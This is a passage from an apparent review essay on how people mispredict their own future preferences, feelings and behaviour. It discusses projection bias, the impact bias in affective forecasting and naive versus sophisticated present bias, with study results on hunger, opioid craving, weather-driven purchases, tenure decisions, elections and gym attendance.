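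| | Would be hungry when it came | Would be full when it came |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Workers correctly took account of how hungry they would be, but their hunger at the time of choosing also affected their choices, even though it should have had no bearing on what they would want in a week. If the 78% and the 26% show what people really want when hungry and when full, they imply a rough value for *α*. When hungry workers chose for a time when they would be full, the share choosing chocolate was 16 percentage points too high, out of a possible 52, which makes *α* about 0.3. When full workers chose for a time when they would be hungry, the share was 22 points too low, which makes *α* about 0.4. However, the percentage of people who choose chocolate is not a measure of utility, and even the 78% and the 26% come from choices made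 a week ahead.

An earlier draft of the paper, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), describes a study in which researchers asked some supermarket shoppers to eat a muffin before shopping. Items not on their shopping lists made up 34% of their purchases, compared with 51% for shoppers who had no muffin. This is weaker evidence, because an unplanned purchase need not be a mistake, and a hungry shopper may plan to eat the food that evening.

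Loewenstein and Adler (1995) compared people's forecasts with what the same people later wanted, which neither of the previous studies did. They used the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. They showed participants a mug and asked them to write on a form the price at which they would sell it once they owned it. Later the participants received the mug and filled in the same form. According to the 2000 draft, 14 people at Carnegie Mellon University predicted $3.73 on average and then asked for $5.40. At the University of Pittsburgh, 22 people predicted $3.27 and asked for $4.56. Owners who had made no prediction asked for $6.46 at Carnegie Mellon and $4.98 at Pittsburgh. Perhaps writing down a low price led people to ask for less later, in which case the true error was larger than the measured one.

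Much of the later research concerns "hot" states, such as thirst, fear or craving, and "cold" states, in which such feelings are absent. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* explains that people in a cold state underestimate how much a hot state will change their preferences and behaviour. For example, smokers who are not craving a cigarette underestimate how much they will value one during a craving.

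Badger and colleagues (2007) tested this with people who had severe cravings. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes how they followed 13 heroin addicts who were abstaining with the help of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Over eight weeks, the patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine, either of which they would receive five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when they chose just before a dose, while they were craving it, and at $35 when they chose just after one.

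The patients would be craving again in five days, so those who gave the $60 figure were already in the state they were predicting. The formula gives an *α* of 25/60, or about 0.4, if a dose is worth nothing to someone who has just had one, and a higher *α* if it is worth something. The 0.4 estimate is close to the figures from the snack experiment, but it is based on the medians of a very small group.

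Craving may also make people impatient, but impatience can't account for the result. Giordano, Bickel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2002), in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin*, found that delay reduced the value of both heroin and money more when patients were deprived of opioids. That kind of impatience wouldn't make a craving patient prefer a dose in five days to cash in five days.

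A more serious worry is that the participants may not have been typical. Giordano and colleagues also studied 13 patients on buprenorphine for eight weeks, quite possibly the same ones. According to *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, another 13 joined that study but did not continue, because they failed to give drug-free urine samples or did not come back. People who can't stay off heroin for eight weeks may be worse at predicting their cravings than people who can.

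### Weather and real purchases

Outside the laboratory, economists have mostly studied projection bias using the weather, which affects what people want to buy but doesn't depend on who they are. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied orders of cold-weather clothing and equipment. Someone who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much they will want it and change their mind once it arrives. A temperature 30°F (about 17°C) lower on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by 3.95 percent. The effect is modest for such a large temperature difference, but returns are valuable evidence because they show customers reversing their own decisions.

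In the largest study, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) used more than 40 million vehicle sales to examine how much the weather at the time of purchase influenced buyers' choices. In an earlier version, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, they reported that the weather strongly affected sales of convertibles, four-wheel drives and black cars. They also found, in four million house sales, that a swimming pool or central air conditioning added more to the value of a house that went under contract in summer than in winter.

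Cars and houses last for years, so the weather on one day should hardly matter. It can matter a little, because someone who buys a convertible can put the roof down that afternoon. People who buy houses in summer may also differ from those who buy in winter. The published paper on cars no longer has "projection bias" in its title, and lists it with present bias and salience as a possible influence on buyers. That seems right, because sales records don't show how much people expected to enjoy what they bought.

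*Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* reports that the weather at the time of purchase heavily influenced advance ticket sales for an outdoor cinema, although it made no difference to the evening of the film and customers could check a reliable forecast. Immediate use can't explain this effect because the tickets were for a later date, but this finding, too, fits several psychological explanations.

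Solar panels have become a popular test, but they raise a different difficulty because buyers can mispredict the panels' output as well as their own tastes. *Sunspots that matter* found that weekly installations rose by about 4.7% when sunshine in the purchase period was one standard deviation above its usual level. In *Projection Bias in the Decision to Go Solar*, Liao (2016) found that California households were more likely to cancel their contracts if bad weather followed the signing, while non-residential customers seemed unaffected. Liao traced most of the effect to mistaken predictions of how well the panels would perform, so these households' tastes may not have changed.

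Filippini and Garnache (2026) give the most recent estimate in *Projection Bias in Durable Goods Investment*. They used the European energy crisis of 2022–2023, when electricity prices rose sharply in some regions of Norway but not in others. New solar capacity grew by a yearly average of 556% in the high-price municipalities relative to the rest. From this they estimated that households put about 70% of the weight on current prices when judging whether panels would pay off in the long run. This figure measures how far people extrapolate prices, and nobody in 2022 knew how long the crisis would last. It is therefore not equivalent to an *α* of 0.7 and shouldn't be averaged with figures for hunger or craving.

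There are still few empirical studies of projection bias. In *Time's Influence*, a systematic review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2025) found 18 that met their criteria, compared with 78 of present bias. Several of the 18 concern weather or air pollution. In one, people were willing to pay more for cleaner air if asked on a day when the air was bad.

### Rival explanations

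Salience means that whatever catches a person's attention gets extra weight. On a sunny day a car buyer may notice the folding roof and forget about luggage space, even if she could predict quite accurately how much she would enjoy driving with the roof down. The weather studies can't separate salience from projection bias, and *Sunspots that matter* names both as likely causes. A returned coat shows that the customer made a mistake, but either salience or projection bias could have caused it.

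The experiments with mugs and buprenorphine are more informative here. Participants had seen the mug before they predicted their price, and the patients were asked only about the extra dose, so they had to think about it whenever they chose. Their attention to the object can't have differed much, but how much they valued it did. Craving may well make the relief of craving more salient, but then salience describes how projection bias comes about and is no longer a rival explanation.

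People may also learn something from their present state. A cold day may show someone that their old coat is too thin, which makes ordering a new one sensible. They should then be happy to keep it, however, so learning does not obviously explain the extra returns that Conlin and colleagues found. Cold days might also prompt less committed customers to order, and those customers might return more of what they buy. This possibility is harder to rule out. Learning explains the laboratory results even less well, because office workers get hungry every day, and the patients studied by Giordano and colleagues had little left to learn about craving after being dependent on opioids for nearly 12 years on average.

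Misattribution concerns memories of past enjoyment. A woman who drank lemonade when she was very thirsty may remember it as delicious, crediting the lemonade for pleasure that came from her thirst. Her predictions of how much she will enjoy lemonade then depend on how thirsty she was last time, whereas with projection bias they depend on how thirsty she is now. The two are easy to confuse when people buy cars, because a buyer who enjoys a test drive in the sunshine may credit the car for pleasure that came from the weather.

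Experiments that alter only the present state can distinguish projection bias from misattribution. Shoppers who ate a muffin presumably had much the same memories of food as those who did not. The heroin patients had the same long history with opioids whether they chose before or after a dose. Under misattribution, patients who had just felt a dose relieve their craving should, if anything, have remembered it more fondly and valued it more, but they valued it less. So misattribution does not explain these results, though it may add to people's errors in everyday life. To measure it separately, researchers would have to vary how hungry people were when they first tasted a food and keep their hunger the same when they chose it again.

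### Slow changes

The formula applies to any change in tastes, and Loewenstein and colleagues meant it to cover slow changes as well as quick ones like hunger. In their 2000 draft, they acknowledged that the evidence for slow changes is weaker, because researchers can't study how people adapt to new circumstances in a controlled experiment and often compare one group's predictions with another group's experience.

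Addiction is an intermediate case, since it builds up over months or years. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey of American high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Only 15% thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42% were, and 28% smoked daily. Projection bias would produce this error in people who have not yet felt a strong craving. But students who smoked more than a pack a day were also too optimistic. Of these students, 68% expected to be smoking in five years, and 80% still smoked at least half a pack a day. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that overconfidence about self-control may explain part of the error in both groups.

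Values differ from hunger even more. An adult has been hungry thousands of times and knows how hunger changes the appeal of food, but the 26-year-old surgeon has never been 40 and may not know whether she will care more or less about achievement by then. The formula assumes that she knows the direction. If she did, and her *α* were below 1, her forecast would move part of the way towards the right answer and so beat the no-change baseline.

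The long-term evidence doesn't fit that pattern. The MIDUS panel's forecasts of life satisfaction were less accurate than the no-change baseline, and the students in Molouki and colleagues' study expected too much improvement. People with projection bias should predict too little change in the right direction, so no *α* between 0 and 1 produces these results. Projection bias may have affected both groups, but it can't have been the main source of error.

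Projection bias is more relevant to values when someone makes a lasting decision in a passing state. A doctor might accept a surgical training place after an exhilarating week in the operating theatre. Her regard for achievement need not have changed, but she may overestimate how much she will enjoy operating in an ordinary week ten years later. Loewenstein and colleagues expect the same bias in decisions about marriage, divorce and having children, though they argue this mainly by analogy with purchases. The bias may also affect how people predict their attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that attitudes tend to drift back to a settled level, so a person could easily mistake a temporary change for a permanent one.

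## Predicting future feelings

People often want things because they expect to enjoy them, so if they are wrong about how much they will enjoy something, they may rank their options wrongly. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) point out that consumers who overestimate how much pleasure a car will bring, and for how long, might do better to spend the money on something else.

Psychologists call the prediction of feelings affective forecasting. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) accepts that people get easy comparisons right, such as whether they would enjoy a weekend in Paris more than gallbladder surgery, but argues that they overestimate how long their feelings will last. This error is part of what psychologists now call the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. How long feelings last matters for decisions such as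 whether to marry or divorce, which depend less on the first week's joy or misery than on the years that follow.

### Break-ups and tenure decisions

In their first study, Gilbert and colleagues asked students at the University of Texas how happy they were in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through the break-up of a close relationship averaged 5.27, and predicted that they would average 3.89 two months after a break-up. The 36 students who had gone through one in the past two months averaged 5.42, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Single students were more accurate in predicting how happy they would be six months into a new relationship. Their predictions averaged 5.79, and students who had been in a relationship for up to six months averaged 5.91.

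The students who made predictions and those who had broken up were different people, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some of those who had broken up had presumably ended the relationship themselves and were glad of it. Gilbert and colleagues therefore studied an event that hardly anyone chooses, being denied tenure (a permanent academic post). They asked 33 assistant professors how happy they would be in each of the ten years after getting or failing to get tenure, and compared the answers with the current happiness of people at the same university whose tenure had already been decided.

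| | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness | People reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got tenure, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Failed to get tenure, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Got tenure, years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
| Failed to get tenure, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |

The assistant professors expected the tenure decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points to their happiness in the first five years, but the actual difference was about 0.5. Their forecasts for the following five years were nearly right. They knew they would recover from being denied tenure, but they seem to have overestimated how long it would take.

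This is one of the best-known results in the field, but the figure for failed candidates in the first five years comes from seven people. The 95% confidence interval based on their answers alone runs from about 2.9 to 6.5, which includes the prediction of 3.42. The study is more persuasive alongside the other five in the paper, which found errors in the same direction for events including an election defeat and a job rejection.

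### Why people might expect too much

Gilbert and colleagues listed six possible causes of the error, some of them simple. People may imagine a worse event than the one that happens, or they may exaggerate on purpose. A student might tell herself that failing algebra would ruin her life, for example, to make herself stay in and study. Most of the research has focused on two other causes.

Immune neglect is the failure to foresee how well one will come to terms with a bad event. After a rejection, people reinterpret what happened, deciding that the partner was never right for them or that the job would have been dull. This eases the pain faster than time alone would. It works best when people don't notice they are doing it, because an excuse gives little comfort once they recognise it as one. So people learn little about this ability from experience, and leave it out of their forecasts.

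If this account is right, the bias should be larger for bad events than for good ones, since people don't try to argue themselves out of being happy. The students' forecasts fit this prediction: they were off by 1.5 points for a break-up and about 0.1 for a new relationship. Gilbert and colleagues also compared situations where people could easily explain away a bad event with situations where they could not. Forecasters expected to feel bad for the same length of time in both.

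Immune neglect can't explain why people also overestimate the effects of good events. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) proposed a second cause. Focalism is the tendency to concentrate on one event and forget the rest of life. A football fan who predicts his mood for the Monday after a big game thinks about little except the game. On Monday, classes, a deadline and cooking dinner take up most of his attention. His forecast was wrong because he expected to spend much more of the day thinking about football.

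Wilson and colleagues reasoned that people should make better forecasts if they first thought about what else they would be doing. Two months before a game, they asked 27 fans at the University of Virginia to predict their happiness on the days after a win or a loss, on a nine-point scale. Some of the fans first filled in a diary for a day soon after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on things like classes, meals and friends. After Virginia won, the fans who had not filled in the diary reported being 0.14 points less happy than usual the next day, though they had predicted being 1.43 points happier. Those who had filled it in reported being 0.54 points less happy than usual, and had predicted being only 0.08 points happier.

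With so few fans, the difference between the two groups' errors did not reach conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.10). Another study supports the explanation more directly. On Mondays and Tuesdays after games, Wilson and colleagues asked fans at two universities to write down what they had been thinking about that day. Only three of the 283 thoughts they listed were about the game.

### Are forecasters answering a different question?

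Most of these studies share a procedure that may exaggerate the error. Researchers ask people to imagine that an event has happened and to predict how happy they will be in general. After the event, they ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argued that people take the first question to be about the event, because the researcher has just brought it up. A John McCain supporter who predicted that he would be miserable if Barack Obama won may have meant that he would be miserable whenever he thought about the result. His forecast may have been right even if he later says that he is fairly happy in general.

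This differs from focalism, in which people understand that the question is about their general mood but wrongly expect the event to dominate it.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 394 students around the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, half the students predicted how happy they would be in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would be about his winning. The wording made almost no difference: Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale, and McCain's supporters 3.01 and 3.06. In the days after the election, some students reported their general happiness and others their happiness about the result. The forecasts were too extreme compared with general happiness, by about 0.5 of a standard deviation for Obama's supporters and 1.4 for McCain's. They were about right for McCain's supporters compared with happiness about the result,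 and slightly too low for Obama's.

Forecasts correlated 0.89 with later feelings about the election result but only 0.30 with later general happiness. The first figure slightly overstates how accurate the forecasts were. It combines Obama's and McCain's supporters, so it partly reflects that both groups knew which side would be pleased.

Levine and colleagues then asked other students how they had understood the question. Of 99 students who predicted how happy they would be in general after their candidate won the next election, at least three-quarters said they had taken the question to be about their feelings towards the result. These students also predicted more happiness than those who had read the question as intended.

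Researchers used an exam to test whether clearer wording would help. Most students in a psychology course got a lower grade than they had expected. Those who had answered the usual question had predicted a general happiness of 4.42 if they got such a grade, but reported 6.36. Other students had first answered two extra questions, about how happy they would be with the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. They predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error a third as large. They also came close when predicting their feelings about the grade itself, forecasting 4.34 and later reporting 4.04.

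The extra questions probably did more than clear up a misunderstanding. Asking a student whether a grade will affect her overall mood prompts her to consider that it might not, which could also reduce focalism. Levine and colleagues reply that the questions didn't mention anything else in the students' lives, and that nearly all the students still took the grade into account. But in their own follow-up with 163 students, the extra questions raised predicted happiness by about 1.5 points, and the change in how students said they had read the question accounted for only about 0.14 of this. Two multiple-choice items are a crude measure of what someone understood, so the true share is probably larger. Even so, misreading may explain much less of the improvement than the exam results suggest.

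Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies, covering 9,870 participants. They expressed overestimation as Hedges's *g*, which, like *d*, gives a difference in units of standard deviation.

| What people reported afterwards | Average overestimate (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General feelings, after a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| General feelings, immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
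| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

They concluded that people are fairly accurate about their feelings towards an event, even after a delay, because 0.37 does not differ significantly from zero. But only seven studies fall into this group. Five found overestimates of between 0.58 and 0.80, and two found errors in the opposite direction. These results are too few and too mixed to show that people are accurate.

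Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well* (2013). They argued that Levine and colleagues had ignored evidence against their view, run methodologically weak experiments and misclassified some studies in the meta-analysis. In classifying studies, Levine and colleagues counted any interval as a delay, even a few minutes or a couple of unrelated questions. In one study, people read about a child's death, then said how well written the story was before reporting their feelings. The average of 0.80 therefore mixes delays of minutes with delays of months or years. Levine and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). They defended the distinction between feelings about an event, which they think people predict well, and general mood, which people overestimate.

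Later work by some of the same researchers supports the distinction and partly supports each side. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench and colleagues (2019) studied 643 students waiting for an exam grade and 706 Americans around the 2016 election. They separated how intensely people felt about the event, how often they felt that way, and their overall mood. People predicted intensity more accurately than frequency or mood, and they overestimated the effect on their mood more as time passed. In further experiments, errors about frequency came from changes in how often people thought about the event, much as focalism would predict. Errors about intensity came from changes in how important the event seemed to them.

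Research on the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows that people can feel strongly about an event without much change in their everyday mood. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries for several days, a few months before the attacks and again a few months after. Their everyday feelings were much the same in both periods, but when researchers asked specifically about the attacks, the same people reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. Doré and colleagues (2016) found that people could predict such feelings about the attacks quite accurately, even years ahead. This is easier than predicting a reaction to something new, because they already knew how the attacks made them feel.

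### Who will be happier, and by how much

A forecast can be wrong about how happy people will be but right about which of them will be happiest, as the friends' forecasts were in the example about city life. In a meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling (2012) found that people did badly on absolute accuracy (the difference between predicted and actual feelings) but better on relative accuracy (the correlation between the two).

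Levine and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.28 between predicted and actual feelings across 16 studies. Some of that correlation may have little to do with foresight, because a cheerful person will probably predict a cheerful future and have one, whatever happens in between. In the American panel on life satisfaction, people's current ratings predicted their later ones better than their forecasts did.

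To choose well, people need to predict how much better they will feel with one option than with another, and neither kind of accuracy quite measures this. The assistant professor deciding whether to spend her weekends on another article needs to know how much happier she will be with tenure than without it, not whether she will be happier than her colleagues. If people exaggerated the effects of every option equally, they would still rank the options correctly. But they would give up too much money, time or sleep to get the best one if they didn't exaggerate the value of those as much.

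In studies published since 2019, people have fairly consistently overestimated how strongly they would feel unpleasant emotions, but they have underestimated pleasant ones about as often as they have overestimated them. For example, Aitken and colleagues (2021) found that people expected to feel more nervous and frustrated, and less confident and proud, about running a race than they did. Someone with these expectations might decide not to enter the race.

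### Recent elections

Elections are useful to researchers because millions of people face the same event on a known date. The early studies suggested that the results hardly affect people's happiness. In one study, described by Wilson and colleagues (2000), voters expected the election of a governor to affect their happiness a month later, but supporters of both candidates were as happy then as they had been before the election.

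Findings from more recent elections are less uniform. Dolan (2024) reports in *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* that people generally expected to feel more strongly after that election than they did. But Donald Trump supporters who held particularly negative beliefs about Joe Biden felt more intense emotions than they had predicted. Perhaps they kept thinking about the result, in which case focalism would have made little difference to their forecasts.

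*Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examined how accurately people predicted both their emotional reactions to the election and changes in more enduring traits, including their views of themselves and the world. Stavrova et al. (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, surveyed 623 Americans up to seven times, from three weeks before the vote to sixteen weeks after it, and found that such traits did change. Democratic supporters became less happy, less optimistic and less trusting of institutions, and felt less in control of their lives. They also became more cynical and more inclined to believe in conspiracies. Republican supporters changed in the opposite direction. Some of the changes were still present four months after the election.

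A Democrat who had read the research of the 1990s and expected to recover within a few weeks might therefore have been wrong. Stavrova and colleagues note that earlier studies of elections in the Netherlands, Britain and Japan found no significant changes in well-being, while several American studies found some. Four months is also too short to show whether the changes were permanent. People generally overestimate how much events will affect them, but that doesn't mean events have no effect, and someone who always expected to recover quickly would also make mistakes.

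### German forecasts five years ahead

The dispute over wording matters much less when researchers don't mention an event. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, people reported how satisfied they were with their lives and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Researchers could compare each forecast with the same person's reported satisfaction five years later.

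Schwandt (2016), in *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Wellbeing*, compared more than 130,000 German forecasts of life satisfaction with the satisfaction people later reported. Young adults expected their satisfaction to rise, but it did not. At age 21, their forecasts were about 10% too high, or roughly 0.7 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10 if average satisfaction is near 7. Older people expected a decline that did not come, and at 68 their forecasts were 4 to 5% too low. A much smaller American panel showed a similar pattern, so it is probably not specific to Germany.

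These errors look like mistaken beliefs about ageing rather than the impact bias, since nobody was thinking about a particular event. Young people may assume that the career and family they hope for will make them more satisfied, and older people may assume that life gets worse.

*(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2019) used the same kind of forecast to study people who had recently gone through a major event, such as marrying or losing a spouse. Newly married people expected to be more satisfied in five years than they turned out to be, while recently widowed people expected to be less satisfied than they were. Both groups seem to have underestimated how much they would get used to their new circumstances. The question didn't mention the marriage or the death, so they can't have misread it as being about either. This makes the study some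 of the best evidence that people fail to foresee adaptation. It doesn't show whether they had made the same mistake before the event, when a forecast might still have affected a decision to marry.

### How large is the error?

People's predictions of how they will feel just after an event have an average error close to zero. The best estimate is that they overestimate their later feelings about it by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8.

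For general mood, the usual method gives an overestimate of about 0.8 standard deviations, partly because of its wording. In the exam study, the error among students with disappointing grades was about 1.1 standard deviations with the usual question and 0.35 after the extra questions. If the extra questions reduced focalism as well as confusion, they also removed some of the real error, and the true figure for these students lies between the two. That figure can't be applied directly to divorce or bereavement, because a poor grade is a mild disappointment and the students reported their mood within a week.

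A medical graduate who dreads being turned down for surgical training is probably right about how she would feel on the day she was rejected, and perhaps about how she would feel whenever a friend talked about operating. She is more likely to be wrong about how she would feel on an ordinary afternoon the following spring, when she would have other patients and worries. If she applies for a speciality she likes less only because she fears a miserable year, she may be giving up surgery to avoid a few bad weeks.

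## Knowing one's own present bias

Someone can know exactly what she wants and still mispredict what she will do. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, most people would be inclined to put the work off, even though it means an extra hour. This is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate costs and rewards. People with this bias can still predict their own behaviour correctly if they know how strong it is.

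### The formula

Economists usually write present bias as

*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is utility now, *u*₁ is utility in the next period, and so on. The discount factor *δ* represents ordinary impatience, which reduces the weight of later utility by the same proportion for each period of delay. *β* reduces the weight of all future utility equally, whether it comes tomorrow or in ten years. If *β* is 1, the person has no present bias.

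Suppose *β* is 0.8 and *δ* is 1. In February both dates are in the future, so the seven hours feel like 5.6 and the eight hours like 6.4, and the person prefers to work on 1 April. When that day comes, the seven hours count in full while the eight still feel like 6.4, so she puts the work off.

Her predictions about her own behaviour depend on the *β* she believes she will have in future, which economists write as *β̂*. A naive person has a *β̂* of 1, so she expects to have no present bias from tomorrow onwards. A sophisticated person's *β̂* equals her actual *β*. A partly naive person knows that she will be biased but underestimates how much, so her *β̂* lies between *β* and 1.

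### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the effect of these beliefs with an example. A man who goes to the cinema every Saturday has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so he gives up 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of enjoyment, depending on the week. The report's benefit comes later and is the same whichever week he chooses, so he only has to compare the enjoyment he would miss. His *β* is 1/2, and there is no other discounting.

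A man without present bias would compare 3 with 5, 8 and 13, and write the report in week one.

A naive man compares a cost of 3 now with half of 5, or 2.5, and decides to write the report in week two. He expects to keep to this plan because he thinks he will then compare 5 with the full 8. But in week two he compares 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and waits again. In week three he compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits again, so he has to write the report in week four and misses the best film.

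A sophisticated man works backwards. He knows that in week three he would compare 8 with 6.5 and wait. So in week two, putting the report off means writing it in week four, which feels like a cost of 6.5. Writing it now costs 5, so he does. In week one he foresees that he will write it in week two, so he compares 3 with half of 5 and waits.

| Week | Cost of writing it now | How waiting feels to the naive man | How waiting feels to the sophisticated man |
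|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (expects to write it in week 2) | 2.5 (expects to write it in week 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (expects to write it in week 3) | 6.5 (expects to write it in week 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (has to write it in week 4) | Already written |
| 4 | 13 | No choice | Already written |

The two men have the same tastes and the same bias, and differ only in what they expect themselves to do in week three. The naive man's forecast raises his cost from 5 to 13. Present bias raises the sophisticated man's cost by only 2, because he writes the report in week two instead of week one.

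Partial knowledge of one's own bias may not help. If the man thinks his *β* is 0.6, he expects to compare 8 with 7.8 in week three and wait, so he writes the report in week two. If he thinks it is 0.7, he expects to compare 8 with 9.1 and write the report in week three, so he puts it off in week two and ends up writing it in week four, like the naive man.

Knowing one's own present bias can even make things worse when the pleasure comes first. Suppose the man has a ticket for one film, which he can use on any of four Saturdays, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him, in that order. Without present bias he would wait for the last one. The naive man plans to do the same in the first two weeks, since half of 13 is more than 3 or 5, but in week three he takes the film worth 8. The sophisticated man knows he would give in that week, so in week two he would compare 5 with half of 8 and go.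 He foresees this as well, so in week one he compares 3 with half of 5 and goes to the worst film.

In both versions the sophisticated man acts sooner than the naive one. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, tested this by giving people a real task to do on one of three dates. Sophisticated participants did the task significantly later than naive ones. Cerrone and Lades used a new measure of sophistication, so either the measure or the theory may be wrong.

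### What the naive man gets wrong

The naive man judges his own tastes correctly and is wrong only about what he will do. Before the first Saturday, he would have said that week one was the best time to write the report, and he would say the same after missing the best film. With projection bias or the impact bias, by contrast, people misjudge what they will like or how they will feel.

At 30, the young surgeon may care about achievement as much as ever and like operating as much as she expected, but have opened few of the textbooks she planned to study in the evenings. The no-change baseline for her behaviour is what she has been doing lately, which may be very different from what she wants to do.

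This description of the error treats the plan as the person's real preference and the delay as a lapse. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this view is natural in most situations, but they acknowledge that putting off the work on 1 April also reflects a preference.

### Measuring self-knowledge

To estimate *β* and *β̂*, economists need to know how people want to behave, how they expect to behave and how they actually behave. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) explain that if people expect to exercise less than they would like, they know they are present-biased, so *β̂* is below 1. If they exercise less than they expect, *β* is below *β̂*.

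Researchers can easily record how often people expect to go to the gym and how often they actually go. To find out how much people want to go, they ask what people would pay for an incentive. Suppose a woman expects to go eight times next month, and a researcher offers her a dollar per visit. If she had no present bias, the offer would be worth about $8 to her. If she would give up $10 for it, the other $2 is what she would pay to get herself to go more often.

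Carrera and colleagues did not reward people for accurate forecasts. A reward would have given participants who knew about their present bias a reason to forecast too many visits, to push themselves to go.

### Gyms

The best-known field evidence comes from *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006), which studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid more than $70 a month went about 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them over $17. With a ten-visit pass, they could have paid $10 a visit, and 80% of them would have saved money. The average loss over a whole membership was about $600.

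Gym members on monthly contracts were slow to cancel. On average, 2.3 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187. Someone who knows she is lazy might choose a monthly fee because it makes each extra visit free, but that wouldn't explain the delay in cancelling. DellaVigna and Malmendier think members overestimated either their future self-control or how efficiently they would fit in visits, though they accept that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings.

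They also asked 48 gym-goers in a shopping mall how often they expected to go in the next month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, more than twice the 4.2 that club members made, but this comparison is weak because the two groups were different people. The researchers then asked the same 48 people to suppose that they would go five times a month, and 30 preferred the ten-visit pass. Most would therefore probably choose sensibly if their forecasts were realistic.

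In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) compared people's forecasts of their gym visits with the visits they made. The 111 participants, at the University of California, Berkeley, did not exercise regularly at a gym. Before a month in which some of them earned $100 for going twice a week, they predicted 2.5 to 5.5 times as many later visits as they made. In an earlier version of the paper, Acland and Levy calculated that people with a *β* of 0.7 would believe it was 0.9, but the calculation relies on strong assumptions.

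Acland and Levy also reported that the payments created a gym habit that participants failed to foresee. According to the published *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, this result came from misreported estimates, and the correct ones do not show a habit. The comment does not dispute the overprediction, which was common among participants whether or not they had been eligible for the $100.

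Carrera and colleagues ran the largest of these gym experiments, with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants expected to go 11.5 times in the next four weeks without payment, but those who were paid nothing went 7.2 times. Participants had averaged 6.9 visits in the four weeks before the study, so as a group they would have predicted much more accurately by assuming no change.

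Participants were much better at predicting how they would respond to money. They expected a payment of $7 per visit to add 6.2 visits, and it added 6.1. People who forecast more visits also tended to make more. Carrera and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.55 and *β̂* at 0.84, so people foresaw about a third of their present bias.

### Tedious work, phones and loans

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Over seven weeks, they chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks when they had to start at once, which gives a *β* of 0.83. They also predicted their immediate choices, and Augenblick and Rabin estimated that participants understood only 9 to 18% of their present bias. That corresponds to a *β̂* of about 0.97 or 0.98, close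 to complete naivety. Because the bias was fairly mild, their prediction errors were smaller than those about the gym.

People seem to know somewhat more about their phone use. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people limit their own future screen time, and the participants' social media use fell substantially. The economists concluded that people are partially unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form. Using a model, they attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. Their June 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, puts the share at about a third, drawing on the same 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Both figures are estimates of how much people overuse social media, whether or not they foresaw it.

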